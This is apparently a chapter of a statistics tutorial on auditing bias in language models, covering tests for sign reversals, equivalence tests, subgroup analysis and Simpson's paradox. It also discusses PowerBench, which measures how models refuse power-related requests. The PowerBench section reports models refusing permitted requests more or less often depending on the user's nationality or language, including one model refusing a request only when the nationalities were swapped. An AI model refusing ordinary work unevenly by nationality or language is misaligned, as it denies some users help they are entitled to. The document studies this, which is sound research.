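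A multilevel model handles this by estimating a separate variance for each level, such as models, customers and contexts, but having few units at a level is still a problem. In their comments on *Interpreting prediction intervals and distributions for decoding biological generality in meta-analyses*, the journal's reviewers warn that t-based prediction intervals from such models are typically too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty in the estimated variances. They recommend a bootstrap or a correction to the degrees of freedom. With only five models, the estimate of the variance between models is rough, so a forecast for a sixth needs a wide interval even if the audit covered hundreds of contexts.

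## Testing for a reversal and counting the contexts on each side

The estimate of −2 in the ten-context example suggests that the model may favour men in one context, but we can't tell from the mean and tau whether it does. A random-effects model doesn't help either, as Zhao and colleagues point out, because it assumes that true effects follow a normal curve. If tau is above zero, part of that curve always lies below zero, so the random-effects model implies a reversal regardless of the data.

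To test for a reversal, the auditor drops the curve, treats the contexts she has tested as a fixed list, and asks whether the tendency's true sign differs among them. The result doesn't extend to an eleventh context, for which she still needs a prediction interval.

### Two contexts

Suppose an auditor picks two contexts in advance and finds effects of +3 points and −2 points, each with a standard error of 1. *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (Miller, Molinari and Stoye, 2024) recommends concluding that the true signs differ if the estimates have opposite signs and each is more than 1.64 standard errors from zero. Her estimates meet both conditions, so she can report a reversal at the 5 per cent level. The p-value is the larger of the two one-sided p-values, 0.023.

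The one-sided cut-off of 1.64 is enough, even though the auditor didn't say beforehand which context would be negative. Several earlier researchers, including Slough and Tyson, used the stricter 1.96. The risk of a false reversal is greatest when one true effect is large and the other is exactly zero. The large effect will almost certainly produce a significant estimate with the right sign, so a false reversal occurs only if the other estimate lands more than 1.64 standard errors from zero on the opposite side, which happens 5 per cent of the time. If it lands equally far out on the same side, the signs agree and there is no false reversal.

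The rule dates from 1993, and Miller and colleagues later rediscovered it. Its p-values are half those of the stricter method. In a study of whether women who are more likely to get mammograms are also more often overdiagnosed, the p-value falls from 0.043 to 0.0215.

When both true effects are zero, the estimates have to stray in opposite directions to cause a false alarm, which happens only 0.5 per cent of the time. This caution near zero has a cost, because the test also misses most real reversals there:

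| True effects, in standard errors | Chance of detecting the reversal |
|---|---|
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 2% |
| +1 and −1 | 7% |
| +2 and −2 | 41% |
| +3 and −3 | 83% |

In the loan example, 576 pairs gave a standard error of about one point. The auditor would need about 5,200 pairs in each context to have an 83 per cent chance of detecting a reversal from +1 point to −1 point.

A cleverer test won't solve this. Miller and colleagues construct one that has a more than 5 per cent chance of detecting any real reversal. It sorts the sizes of the estimates into ten bins and reports a reversal whenever two estimates of opposite sign fall into the same bin. But it would report a reversal for estimates of +0.01 and −0.01, and might no longer report one if either estimate moved further from zero. They don't recommend it, and they prove that among tests where stronger estimates can never undo a finding,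 none is more powerful than the simple rule, except when the two estimates have a strong negative correlation.

Some researchers use a bootstrap instead. They resample the data thousands of times, multiply the two estimates each time, and report a reversal if fewer than 5 per cent of the products are positive. This test is valid but less powerful than the simple rule when the estimates are independent. If they are correlated, its false-alarm rate can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

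Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model assigns every applicant to one of two posts. Each extra woman in the first post means one fewer in the second, so the two estimates are equal in size and opposite in sign, such as +0.3 and −0.3. The same is true in every resample of the data, so the product of the two estimates is always negative. The bootstrap therefore reports a reversal in practically every audit, even if the model ignores gender.

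Estimates from two contexts are independent when each context has its own documents and runs. If the contexts share documents, the estimates are usually positively correlated, because a quirk in a résumé tends to shift both in the same direction. The 1.64 cut-off still holds when the correlation is positive. It has to rise only when the correlation is below about −0.75, and it approaches 1.96 as the correlation approaches −1.

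### Searching among ten contexts

The auditor can't use this rule if she picks the highest and lowest estimates after looking at all ten contexts. The pair +3 and −2 would still give p = 0.023, but that p-value is not adjusted for the search. If the true effect were zero in all ten contexts, 15 per cent of audits would still turn up a pair that passes the rule. If one context had a large positive effect and the other nine had none, 37 per cent would.

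A test that Gail and Simon published in 1985 allows for the search. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions*, describe its statistic as the shortest distance between the estimates and any set of true effects without a reversal. In the ten-context example, the auditor could remove the reversal by moving the −2 up to zero or by moving all eight positive estimates down to zero. In squared standard errors, the distances are

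negative side: (−2)² = 4

positive side: 3 × 3² + 3 × 2² + 2 × 1² = 41

The statistic is the smaller of the two, 4.

The p-value again comes from the worst case without a reversal, in which one context has a large positive effect and the other nine have none. Each of those nine estimates is then equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of negative ones, h, varies like the number of heads in nine coin tosses. The sum of their squares follows a chi-square distribution with h degrees of freedom. Averaging over the possible values of h gives

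p = Σ P(h heads in 9 tosses) × P(χ² with h degrees of freedom > 4) = 0.47

where the sum runs from h = 1 to 9. In this worst case, chance alone would produce an average of 4.5 on the negative side, so a 4 is unremarkable. With two contexts the formula reduces to the 1.64 rule. With ten, the statistic has to reach about 11, which means that a single negative estimate must be 3.3 standard errors below zero.

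A p-value of 0.47 doesn't show that the signs agree. Suppose the true effect in the doubtful context is −2, meaning the model favours men by two points there, and the effects elsewhere are clearly positive. With a standard error of 1, the estimate would fall below −3.3 in only about one audit in ten. The other nine would find no significant reversal. Finding no significant reversal is therefore evidence of a constant sign only if the audit was large enough to detect a reversal.

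The test still helps prevent the opposite mistake of seeing a reversal that the data don't support. Zhao and colleagues applied it to 48 studies of teaching methods that involve more writing. One study had a significantly negative result, but the Gail–Simon p-value was 0.985, so one such result among 48 could easily be due to chance and isn't proof that the method harms some students.

### When nearly all contexts lean one way

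The Gail–Simon test loses power when most estimates are clearly positive, because its worst-case assumption is then far from the truth. Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 contexts with standard errors of 1. The test detected the reversal 94 per cent of the time when half the true effects were +1 and half were −1, but only 3 per cent of the time when 20 were +1 and 80 were −1. This is a serious weakness because auditors usually need to find rare reversals.

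Their own method tests each direction using only the estimates on that side. To test whether any effect is negative, the auditor keeps the negative estimates and doubles their one-sided p-values to account for the selection. If a true effect is zero, half the estimates are negative, so an estimate below −2 is twice as common among the negative estimates as among all of them. The auditor combines the doubled p-values into one, does the same for the positive estimates, and reports the larger of the two combined p-values. In the simulation with 20 positive and 80 negative effects, this method found the reversal about half the time.

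In the ten-context example, the negative side contains only the −2, whose p-value doubles to 0.046. The evidence on the positive side is stronger, so the overall p-value is the same, and the reversal is just significant. But this calculation counts the estimate of exactly 0 as positive. If that estimate were −0.01, the negative side would contain two estimates, and the p-value would be 0.09 or 0.19, depending on how the auditor combined them.

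The tests, including Gail–Simon, can thus give p-values from 0.046 to 0.47 for the same audit. An auditor who chose a test after seeing the results could report whichever conclusion she liked, so she should name her test in advance. Collecting new pairs in the doubtful context would be better still. She would have chosen that context before seeing the new data, so an estimate from those data more than 1.64 standard errors below zero would be good evidence of a negative effect.

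### Counting the positive contexts

All these tests take agreement between the signs as the null hypothesis, so an auditor with little data will rarely find a reversal. Someone who claims that a lean keeps its sign should have to provide evidence for it. The partial conjunction test requires this by making the null hypothesis that fewer than r contexts have a positive effect, which the auditor needs evidence to reject. Egami and Hartman base their sign-generalization test on the partial conjunction test.

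The auditor first calculates a one-sided p-value for a positive effect in each context and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. In the example they are 0.001 (three times), 0.023 (three times), 0.16 (twice), 0.5 and 0.98. To test whether at least r contexts are positive, she leaves out the r − 1 smallest p-values, since those contexts may well be positive even if the claim is false. She then tests whether the remaining p-values still give evidence of a positive effect.

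The Bonferroni version multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number that remain. For r = 4, this gives 7 × 0.023 = 0.16. (If the result is lower than for a smaller r, she keeps the higher figure.) The Fisher version uses all the remaining p-values:

p = P(χ² with 2(K − r + 1) degrees of freedom ≥ −2 Σ log pᵢ)

where K is the number of contexts and the sum runs over the remaining p-values.

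| Claim | Bonferroni p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 positive contexts | 0.014 | below 0.001 |
| At least 4 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| At least 5 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| At least 6 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| At least 7 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

At the 5 per cent level, the Bonferroni version supports a claim of at least three positive contexts, and the Fisher version at least five. The Fisher version supports a higher number because it combines weak evidence from several contexts, but it requires independent estimates. If all ten contexts share the same résumés, the estimates are not independent, and the auditor should claim only that at least three are positive. With either version, she can report the largest supported number without a further correction for having tried several.

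"At least five" is a lower limit, so the other five contexts aren't necessarily negative. Five is also just short of a majority, even though eight of the ten estimates are positive.

For r = 10, only the largest p-value remains, which is 0.98. An auditor can therefore support the every-context claim only if the effect is significantly positive in every context. She doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, but if every true effect were 2.5 standard errors above zero, all ten contexts would pass in only 11 per cent of audits. For all ten to pass in 80 per cent of audits, each effect has to be about 3.7 standard errors above zero. With a lean of one point and the variability of the loan example, this requires about 7,700 pairs per context.

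Making the test cases more representative can also weaken the evidence. Egami and Hartman reanalysed a field experiment in Miami in which door-to-door canvassers spoke to voters to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The outcome was support for an anti-discrimination law, measured before an attack advertisement, immediately after it and in a later survey. Among the participants, the effect was significantly positive at all three points. When Egami and Hartman weighted the participants to represent all registered voters in the county, the three estimates were still positive, but the test no longer supported even one positive effect. Weighting usually increases standard errors, so an auditor who reweights her documents to match real applications will probably need more of them.

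### Limits on both sides at once

The partial conjunction test counts contexts in a direction the auditor chose beforehand. *Simultaneous directional inference* (Heller and Solari, 2023) gives lower limits on the number of contexts in both directions at once, with a 95 per cent chance that all the limits are correct.

One version of their method considers every possible way of labelling the contexts "positive" or "not positive". Ten contexts allow 1,024 labellings. The auditor rejects a labelling if the estimates that contradict it are too strong to be noise, judging them by the same doubled p-values as in Zhao and colleagues' test. The labellings she can't reject show how many contexts could be positive. She can test each labelling at the 5 per cent level without correcting for the number of tests, because only one labelling is true, and she can use shortcuts instead of checking them individually.

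In the ten-context example, the most plausible labelling with three positive contexts marks the three estimates of 3 as positive. The estimates of 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 would then all have to be noise, which Fisher's method rejects (p = 0.03). The best labelling with four positive contexts is not rejected (p = 0.08). If all ten contexts were positive, the −2 would have to be noise, which is also rejected (p = 0.046). So between four and nine contexts are positive. The lower limit is one less than the partial conjunction test's because this method covers both sides.

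The upper limit is as fragile as the conditional test, since replacing 0 with −0.01 would make the range five to ten. It also implies only that at least one context has a zero or negative effect. Heller and Solari's other version gives limits on the number of contexts with strictly negative effects, but with Fisher's method it doesn't establish that there are any here.

Both versions assume that the estimates are independent, so shared résumés are a problem here too. They also assume that each p-value remains valid after the data have determined the direction of its test, which is true for approximately normal estimates. The limits hold for every subset of contexts simultaneously, so the auditor can choose a subset after seeing the results, such as the five busiest contexts, and still get valid limits on how many are positive.

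Heller and Solari illustrate the method with a trial of 1,260 breast cancer patients, which Gail and Simon also used. Half the comparison was chemotherapy with two drugs, and the other half was the same drugs plus tamoxifen. The percentages are patients free of the disease after three years:

| Age and progesterone receptor level | With tamoxifen | Without | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
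| Under 50, low | 59.9% | 43.6% | +2.05 |
| 50 or over, low | 52.6% | 63.9% | −1.64 |
| Under 50, high | 65.1% | 69.8% | −0.76 |
| 50 or over, high | 63.9% | 79.0% | −2.71 |

The Gail–Simon test gives p = 0.088, which doesn't establish a reversal. By the labelling method, tamoxifen had a positive effect in one to three of the four groups. Zhao and colleagues' test gives p = 0.040. Using that test as a first step, Heller and Solari can conclude that tamoxifen helped the first group and harmed the last, but at a 3 per cent level they can conclude nothing. The evidence suggests a reversal, but it depends too much on the choice of test to be a basis for treatment decisions.

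Their second example uses 56 school-level studies of calendars with shorter but more frequent holidays. Using Fisher's method, they conclude that the effect on achievement was positive in at least 10 schools and at most 53, although they can identify only four of the positive schools individually. Counting only significant results would have missed most of this information. Zhao and colleagues found a significant reversal between schools in the same data (Gail–Simon p = 0.011) but not between the schools' 11 districts (p = 0.35). Similarly, an audit that groups employers by industry might miss a reversal between individual employers.

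### Ruling out a reversal that matters

No audit can prove that an effect is exactly zero. Hudson and Shojaie show that the usual likelihood ratio test can never confirm that an effect is present in one group and absent in another, because an estimate is practically never exactly zero. Researchers often call an effect absent if it isn't significant, but that works only if every real effect is large enough for the study to detect almost every time. Otherwise, they can report a small lean in lending as no lean.

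Hudson and Shojaie suggest testing whether the larger effect is more than a chosen multiple of the smaller one. A researcher can choose that multiple without knowing how large the effects are likely to be. An auditor who has already decided how many percentage points matter will probably find an equivalence test more useful.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is large, and the auditor has to show that it is small. Suppose the largest reversal she can tolerate is one point. For each context, she assumes that the true effect is −1 or lower, and rejects this if

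(estimate + 1)/standard error > 1.64

Medical statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test. A full equivalence test adds the matching condition on the other side, to show the effect is between −1 and +1. To rule out a reversal in any context, every context has to pass, again without a correction for multiple tests.

In the ten-context example, the eight contexts with positive estimates pass, but those at 0 and −2 don't. All ten would pass only if the auditor could tolerate a reversal of about 3.6 points (2 + 1.64), which is more than any lean she measured. The audit is too small. With a standard error of 1 and a tolerance of one point, a context whose true effect is zero has a 26 per cent chance of passing. Reducing the standard error to 0.3, which takes about 6,400 pairs in the loan example, raises that chance to 95 per cent.

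Equivalence tests are often the only realistic way to support something close to the every-context claim, because a context with no lean can pass an equivalence test but can pass a test for a positive effect only by chance. The auditor must set the tolerance before she sees the data, and she should exclude contexts where the measurement can only be zero, since they would pass regardless of the model's tendency.

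### Audits with different designs

Two audits can disagree in sign because the auditors used different methods. Slough and Tyson divide the difference between two estimates into noise, a difference between the settings and a difference between the research designs. They call studies harmonised if the studies compare the same two conditions and measure the outcome the same way. A mechanism has sign-congruent external validity if, for almost any comparison and measure, repeating the same study in another setting would not change the sign of the effect.

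They prove that harmonised studies have true effects of the same sign if and only if the mechanism has this property. If the studies aren't harmonised, their true effects can differ in sign even when the mechanism has the property.

In the earlier example with ratings, the model favoured men at a cut-off of 3 and women at a cut-off of 5. Suppose it rates applicants the same way in a hospital and a bank, but the hospital's auditor uses a cut-off of 3 and the bank's auditor uses 5. Comparing their results would show a reversal between the two contexts that comes only from the cut-offs. Different cut-offs can also hide a real reversal.

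However, if the hospital and the bank actually hire by these cut-offs, the reversal in outcomes is real. The cut-off is then part of the context, and imposing a common one would give the wrong answer about who gets hired. Before comparing signs, auditors need to agree on which features belong to the contexts and which to their own methods.

Slough and Tyson prove that adding studies with different designs to a collection never narrows the range of conditions under which design alone produces opposite signs, so adding more audits doesn't remove the problem. They also object to treating differences between designs as random, as Holzmeister and colleagues do when they add a variance for designs to the sampling variance. The objection seems right for a collection of published audits, because nobody drew their designs from a known list. It is weaker when an organiser draws designs at random from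 a pool of submissions, as in the experiments on competition and moral behaviour, because the results then describe that pool.

The theorem concerns what researchers can guarantee, so two audits with different designs may still agree, and probably will if the lean is strong under both. To find out whether design matters, Slough and Tyson recommend first repeating the same design in several settings, then trying different designs in one setting, and only then varying both. An auditor who follows this advice can still use different résumés in every context, as long as she changes the same feature and measures the same outcome each time.

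### Which test fits which claim

The table applies the tests to the three claims, where plus means an advantage for women. "Unresolved" means the ten-context audit neither supports nor refutes the claim.

| Claim | Test that could support it | Test that could refute it | Result in the ten-context audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average effect is positive | The confidence interval for the traffic-weighted mean is entirely above zero | The interval is entirely below zero, or an equivalence test shows that the mean is too small to matter | Supported if all contexts have equal traffic (0.4 to 2.6) |
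| Most contexts are positive | Partial conjunction test for at least 6 of 10 | Heller and Solari's upper limit for positive contexts is 5 or lower | Unresolved (p = 0.09; upper limit of 9) |
| No context is negative | Every context is significantly positive; for reversals above a stated size, every context passes an equivalence test | Gail–Simon test, or the conditional test if the auditor chose it in advance | Unresolved (largest p = 0.98; Gail–Simon p = 0.47) |

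## Stratified evaluation: finding what the sign depends on

The tests in the previous section can show that a tendency changes sign across an auditor's contexts, but not why. To predict the sign in a new context, the auditor has to find a moderator, a property of contexts that the size or sign of the effect depends on. She does this by dividing the contexts into strata by a suspected moderator and comparing the effect across them.

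She should name the property, and any cut-off, before she sees the results. Suppose that in the ten-context example she had planned to compare prompts that ask for reasons with prompts that don't:

| Prompt | Estimates | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for reasons | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | +2.6 | 1.7 to 3.5 |
| Doesn't ask | 2, 1, 1, 0, −2 | +0.4 | −0.5 to 1.3 |

Each average has a standard error of 0.45. To find out whether the strata differ, she tests the difference itself:

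difference = 2.6 − 0.4 = 2.2

standard error = √(0.45² + 0.45²) = 0.63

The difference is 3.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.0005). *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) uses Cochran's Q for the same test. The ten estimates have a Q of 22.5 around their overall average and 10.4 around the averages of their own strata. The remaining 12.1 comes from the difference between the strata, and the auditor compares it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the same p-value.

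Both versions assume that all contexts in a stratum share one true effect. If the true effect may differ between contexts, an ordinary t test on the ten estimates is safer, and gives p = 0.016.

Even a clear difference between strata doesn't establish a reversal. In Godolphin and colleagues' invented example, ten trials test a drug for high blood pressure. The risk of death is 0.77 times the risk without the drug at high doses and 1.08 times at low doses. The difference is highly significant (p = 0.0002), but the interval for low doses runs from 0.94 to 1.24, so low doses may have no effect rather than a harmful one. Similarly, the auditor's second stratum might have a small positive effect. To show that the sign depends on the request for reasons, she would need an average more than 1.64 standard errors below zero in that stratum, as in the rule for two contexts.

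### Significant here, not there

Many researchers conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other, without testing the difference directly. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, illustrates this mistake with two experiments whose estimates are 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference of 15 has a standard error of 14.1 and could easily be chance.

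Horgan (2021), in *p value variability and subgroup testing*, calculates that an experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect has only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting it in each half of its sample. If the true effect is the same in both halves, it will be significant in exactly one of them about half the time.

Martorell and colleagues found a real example in their study of requests for power. They asked whether models refuse more often when a request concerns a group or a whole society instead of one person. With each step up in size, the odds of refusal rose by a factor of 1.68 for requests to reduce someone else's power and 1.62 for requests to gain power at nobody's expense. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but a direct test found no detectable difference between the two.

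Direct tests have the opposite weakness and often miss real differences. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that medical trials are rarely large enough for these tests, so a non-significant result can give "a false sense of consistency". With two strata of equal size, the difference has twice the standard error of the overall average. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as much data as detecting the average.

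Reversals are easier to find than this suggests. If two equal strata have effects of +3 and −1, the average is 1 and the difference is 4. Whenever two equal strata have opposite signs, the difference is more than twice the average, so an audit large enough to detect the average will usually detect the difference too. Reversals are harder to detect in small strata. If only 10 per cent of the pairs come from housing, the difference between housing and the rest has 3.3 times the standard error of the overall average.

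*Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* notes that, for yes/no outcomes, the result can also depend on the unit used to measure the effect. Strata with equal effects in percentage points can have different odds ratios if their starting rates differ, but a true reversal in direction appears on both scales.

### Testing many strata

At a 5 per cent threshold, an auditor who tests ten properties that don't matter has a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Martorell and colleagues use, is less strict and limits the expected share of findings that are false.

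Suppose five properties have p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.21 and 0.64. Bonferroni compares each with 0.01, so only the first is significant. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It finds the largest p-value that is below its limit and treats that one and all smaller ones as significant, which here means the first three. Researchers often report a p-value adjusted by Benjamini–Hochberg as q.

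When most strata clearly lean one way, an ordinary multiple-testing correction makes it harder to find the few that don't. Zhao and colleagues give an extreme example with 100 tests, in which two p-values are 0.001 and the rest are close to 1. Bonferroni multiplies 0.001 by 100 and gets 0.1. Their method from the previous section doubles the two small p-values and corrects only for those two, which gives 0.004. In a simulation of 1,000 tests, 20 had effects in the direction being tested and 980 had effects in the opposite direction. The method found 12.8 of the 20 on average, compared with 10.8 for Bonferroni.

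The most extreme strata are often just the noisiest. The auditor can correct for this with shrinkage, which is what moved the estimate of −2 to −0.6 in the ten-context example. Noisier estimates move further towards the mean:

shrunken estimate = mean + (estimate − mean) × tau²/(tau² + standard error²)

Suppose an auditor has tested thirty occupations, with a mean of +1 and a tau of 1 between occupations. Three of them look like this:

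| Occupation | Estimate | Standard error | Shrunken estimate | Chance that the true effect is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | +1.6 | 0.3 | +1.55 | practically 0% |
| Teachers | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.65 | 99% |
| Drivers | −2.0 | 1.5 | +0.08 | 46% |

Drivers have the lowest raw estimate, but the evidence for a reversal is much stronger for teachers. If the auditor can collect more data in only one occupation, she should probably choose drivers, because their sign is still uncertain.

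Shrinkage assumes that she had no reason to expect the effect to differ in any particular occupation. If she included drivers because an earlier audit had found a reversal there, pulling their estimate towards those for the other occupations could hide a real effect, so she should publish the raw estimates as well.

### When the pooled data reverse every stratum

In Simpson's paradox, an effect has the same sign in every stratum and the opposite sign in the pooled data. *Simpson's Paradox*, an article subtitled "A Logically Benign, Empirically Treacherous Hydra", gives these invented recovery rates:

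| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 15 of 55 (27%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Women | 90 of 140 (64%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| All patients | 105 of 195 (54%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones among both men and women, but more often overall. This happens because women recover far more often than men and make up 72 per cent of the treated patients but only a third of the untreated ones. If both groups had the same mix of men and women as the whole sample, 49 per cent of treated patients would recover, compared with 53 per cent of untreated ones.

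Pooling can also make an effect disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* reproduces Edward Simpson's 1951 numbers, in which treatment helps both men and women but the pooled success rate is exactly 50 per cent with or without it.

The earlier example with strong and weak applications worked the same way. Complete attribute swaps prevent this, but an auditor comparing real men and women in a company's logs needs to do so within strata.

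She should form strata only from properties that the feature can't affect. Suppose a model first summarises each applicant's experience and writes weaker summaries for women. Comparing men and women with equally strong summaries would remove part of the effect she wants to measure.

More commonly, the average has the opposite sign to one of the strata. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models to avoid gender bias and tested their accuracy on questions about nine attributes, such as age and religion. Half the questions gave too little information to answer, so the correct response was a neutral one such as "unknown". Across all questions, accuracy improved for most attributes, but on the unanswerable half, accuracy on questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*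 (2026) therefore recommends interpreting overall and subgroup results together and stating the uncertainty for small groups.

### PowerBench: who gains and who loses

Martorell and colleagues built their strata into their dataset, PowerBench, which has 192 requests of each of four types. In self-empowerment requests, the user gains power and nobody loses any. In disempowerment requests, another party, the target, loses power and the user gains none. In power-grabbing requests, the user takes power from the target. Control requests shift no power. All four types have the same mix of settings, target sizes and user positions, so those properties can't explain a difference between types.

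The system prompt gives the user's country and the request gives the target's nationality. Martorell and colleagues paired the United States and China with their allies, their rivals, neutral countries and each other, and ran every pairing in both directions. They tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones.

In one disempowerment request, a junior teaching assistant wants to end a laboratory group's priority claim on rehabilitation appointments. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, refused to help when the user was American and the group was Chinese, but gave a detailed plan when the nationalities were swapped. Only three of the 24 models refused the first version and only one refused the second, so this request alone is weak evidence.

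The table shows the odds that the models refuse when a country is the target, divided by the odds when the same country is the user. A ratio above 1 means the models favour that country.

| Request type | United States | q | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 1.15 | 0.014 | 0.95 |
| Disempowerment | 0.79 | below 0.001 | 0.94 |
| Power grabbing | 0.84 | below 0.001 | 0.92 |
| Control | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

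The models resist the United States taking power from others, but favour it when nobody loses. This meets the standard for a reversal, though the evidence is weaker than the q-values suggest. The Gail–Simon test over all four request types gives a p-value of about 0.03 if we treat the four estimates as independent. None of the ratios for China differs significantly from 1.

Martorell and colleagues also tested each American ratio directly against the control, and all three differences were significant. Some narrower findings failed this test. For disempowerment requests involving the United States and its allies, the ratio was 0.82 and significant, while the control's was 0.98 and not significant. But the difference between the two ratios was not significant (q = 0.16), so the data don't establish that this bias is specific to power.

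Pooling the request types would have hidden much of the pattern. In a comparison of the American side with the Chinese side, which includes allies, the ratios were 1.18 for self-empowerment, 0.83 for disempowerment and 0.88 for power grabbing. The pooled ratio was 0.91, which was not significant (p = 0.10). The effects are also small. In this comparison, the two sides' raw refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

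The sign changes because each swap combines the two effects mentioned earlier. Models refuse Chinese users more often, which favours the United States, and refuse requests against Chinese targets more often, which protects China. Dividing the first effect by the second predicts the result of exchanging the two countries:

| Request type | Chinese user ÷ American user | Chinese target ÷ American target | Predicted ratio | Observed ratio |
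|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 1.47 | 1.26 | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| Disempowerment | 1.53 | 1.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Power grabbing | 1.36 | 1.46 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Control | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

When the target stands to lose power, the target's nationality matters more than the user's, and the sign reverses. The observed ratios for this single pairing are not significant, but the separate user and target effects, which draw on all the pairings, are significant.

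The sign can also reverse within a stratum. The American advantage in self-empowerment came mostly from requests involving rivals, where the ratio was 1.42. The ratios for allies and neutral countries were 0.94 and 0.93, neither distinguishable from 1, and the direct test confirmed that rivals differ from these two groups (q = 0.006).

### A signed measure and an absolute one

The odds ratios describe what the models have in common. To see whether individual models are biased in different directions, Martorell and colleagues calculated the direction of disagreement, (b − c)/(b + c), for each model.

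Suppose a swap moves one model towards refusal on 60 requests and away from it on 20, and has the reverse effect on another model. Their scores are +0.5 and −0.5. The signed average is zero because the models have no shared lean, while the average of the absolute values, 0.5, shows that each model has a lean of its own.

The absolute value needs the correction for chance mentioned earlier. With four discordant pairs and no bias, the possible results are:

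| Split | Probability | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0, either way | 2/16 | 1 |
| 3 to 1, either way | 8/16 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 2 | 6/16 | 0 |

The expected score is 2/16 × 1 + 8/16 × 0.5 = 0.375. With 10 discordant pairs it is 0.25, and with 100 it is 0.08. Without a correction, the models that change their answers least would look the most biased. Martorell and colleagues therefore subtract the expected score from each model's absolute score.

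After this correction, the average over the three power-shifting types was 0.14 (interval 0.09 to 0.19), compared with 0.01 for the control and −0.004 for the neutral-country swaps described earlier. For disempowerment alone, though, the bias of 0.14 between the American and Chinese sides was not significantly larger than the 0.06 for the neutral pairing.

The correction makes an unbiased model score zero on average, but a biased model's score still depends on the number of changes. If three-quarters of a model's changes go one way in the long run, its true score is 0.5. The corrected score averages about 0.42 with 100 changes but only 0.18 with four, so strata with few changes tend to look less biased than they are. Martorell and colleagues allow for this by comparing the control with individual request types, which are closer to it in number of changes than the pooled data is. The bias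 was significantly larger than the control's in disempowerment and power grabbing, but not in self-empowerment.

### Weighting the models by use

A simple average over 24 models gives a popular model the same weight as an obscure one. Martorell and colleagues therefore also weighted each model by its share of one month's requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. With these weights, the odds ratios between the American and Chinese sides were 0.84 for disempowerment and 0.90 for power grabbing, both significant.

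One model, GPT-5.6-luna, had 40 per cent of the weight, so the weighted average was only about as broad as one over 5.3 equally used models. Leaving GPT-5.6-luna out hardly changed the result, with ratios of 0.90 and 0.91. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and most people use these models through other applications.

These weights also cover only the models. The requests still have equal numbers of each type, and nobody has measured how often real users ask for each. The sign depends on the type, so if most people ask for help with their own advancement and few want to take power from someone else, the total effect could favour American users.

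### One judge, one response and no reasoning

A single model judged every response, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88 per cent of 60 English responses. A second judge found refusals in 12 per cent of responses to the original English requests, against 16 per cent for the first. The two judges agreed on the direction of 71 of 75 changes in refusals of power-grabbing requests when the researchers added nationalities or an AI user. But adding nationalities raised these refusals by about eight points on average, and the judges might agree less often about the much smaller differences between the two directions of a swap.

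Each model answered each version once. Run-to-run variation adds changes in both directions, so it tends to move the direction of disagreement towards zero and can hide a small bias. The study also measured only a model's first reply, not what a persistent user might get.

The most serious limit is probably that the models answered with reasoning disabled, while many deployed models reason by default. When Martorell and colleagues turned reasoning on in eight models, the odds of refusal fell to 0.31 times their former level at the first setting and 0.21 times at the second. They did not repeat the nationality swaps with reasoning on, so the signs in the table may not hold for a model that reasons before answering.

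### Biases that cancel across models but not for a user

The researchers also translated the requests into seven languages. Averaged over models, refusal rates differed by at most five percentage points between languages for any request type. Individual models varied much more:

| Model | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ling-3.0-flash | French, 6.1% | Swahili, 26.0% |
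| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | English, 11.8% | French, 27.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | Chinese, 19.3% | English, 35.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | Swahili, 19.6% | Chinese, 35.1% |

One language would have the highest rate even if language had no effect, so this range also needs a correction for chance. Martorell and colleagues shuffled each model's verdicts among the languages, which typically produced a range of about three points. Of the 22 models with usable answers in Swahili, 20 had a range larger than chance would explain.

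The models' rankings of the languages barely agreed, so the differences between languages are small when averaged across models. But each model tended to refuse requests in the same languages more often across request types. Its language bias is therefore stable, and more requests to the same model won't average it out.

Ling-3.0-flash refuses about a quarter of these requests when they are written in Swahili. MiniMax-M3 has a relatively low refusal rate in Swahili, but that helps a Ling user only if they switch models. The same is true of a company that builds its product on one model, and of its customers.

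The cancellation also requires that no single model dominate the average. The odds of refusing a power-grabbing request in Hindi were 1.19 times the odds in English when models were weighted equally, and 1.31 times when they were weighted by usage. Without GPT-5.6-luna, which refused 15.3 per cent of power-shifting requests in Hindi and 7.6 per cent in English, the usage-weighted ratio fell to 1.06.

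## Where audits of language models found stable signs and where they found reversals

Early audits of language models disagreed about which groups the models favour. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, lists eight. Two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and two got mixed results. In one of the mixed audits, from 2024, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 3 model favoured women's names when choosing among job candidates, but proposed lower salaries for women when given one candidate at a time.

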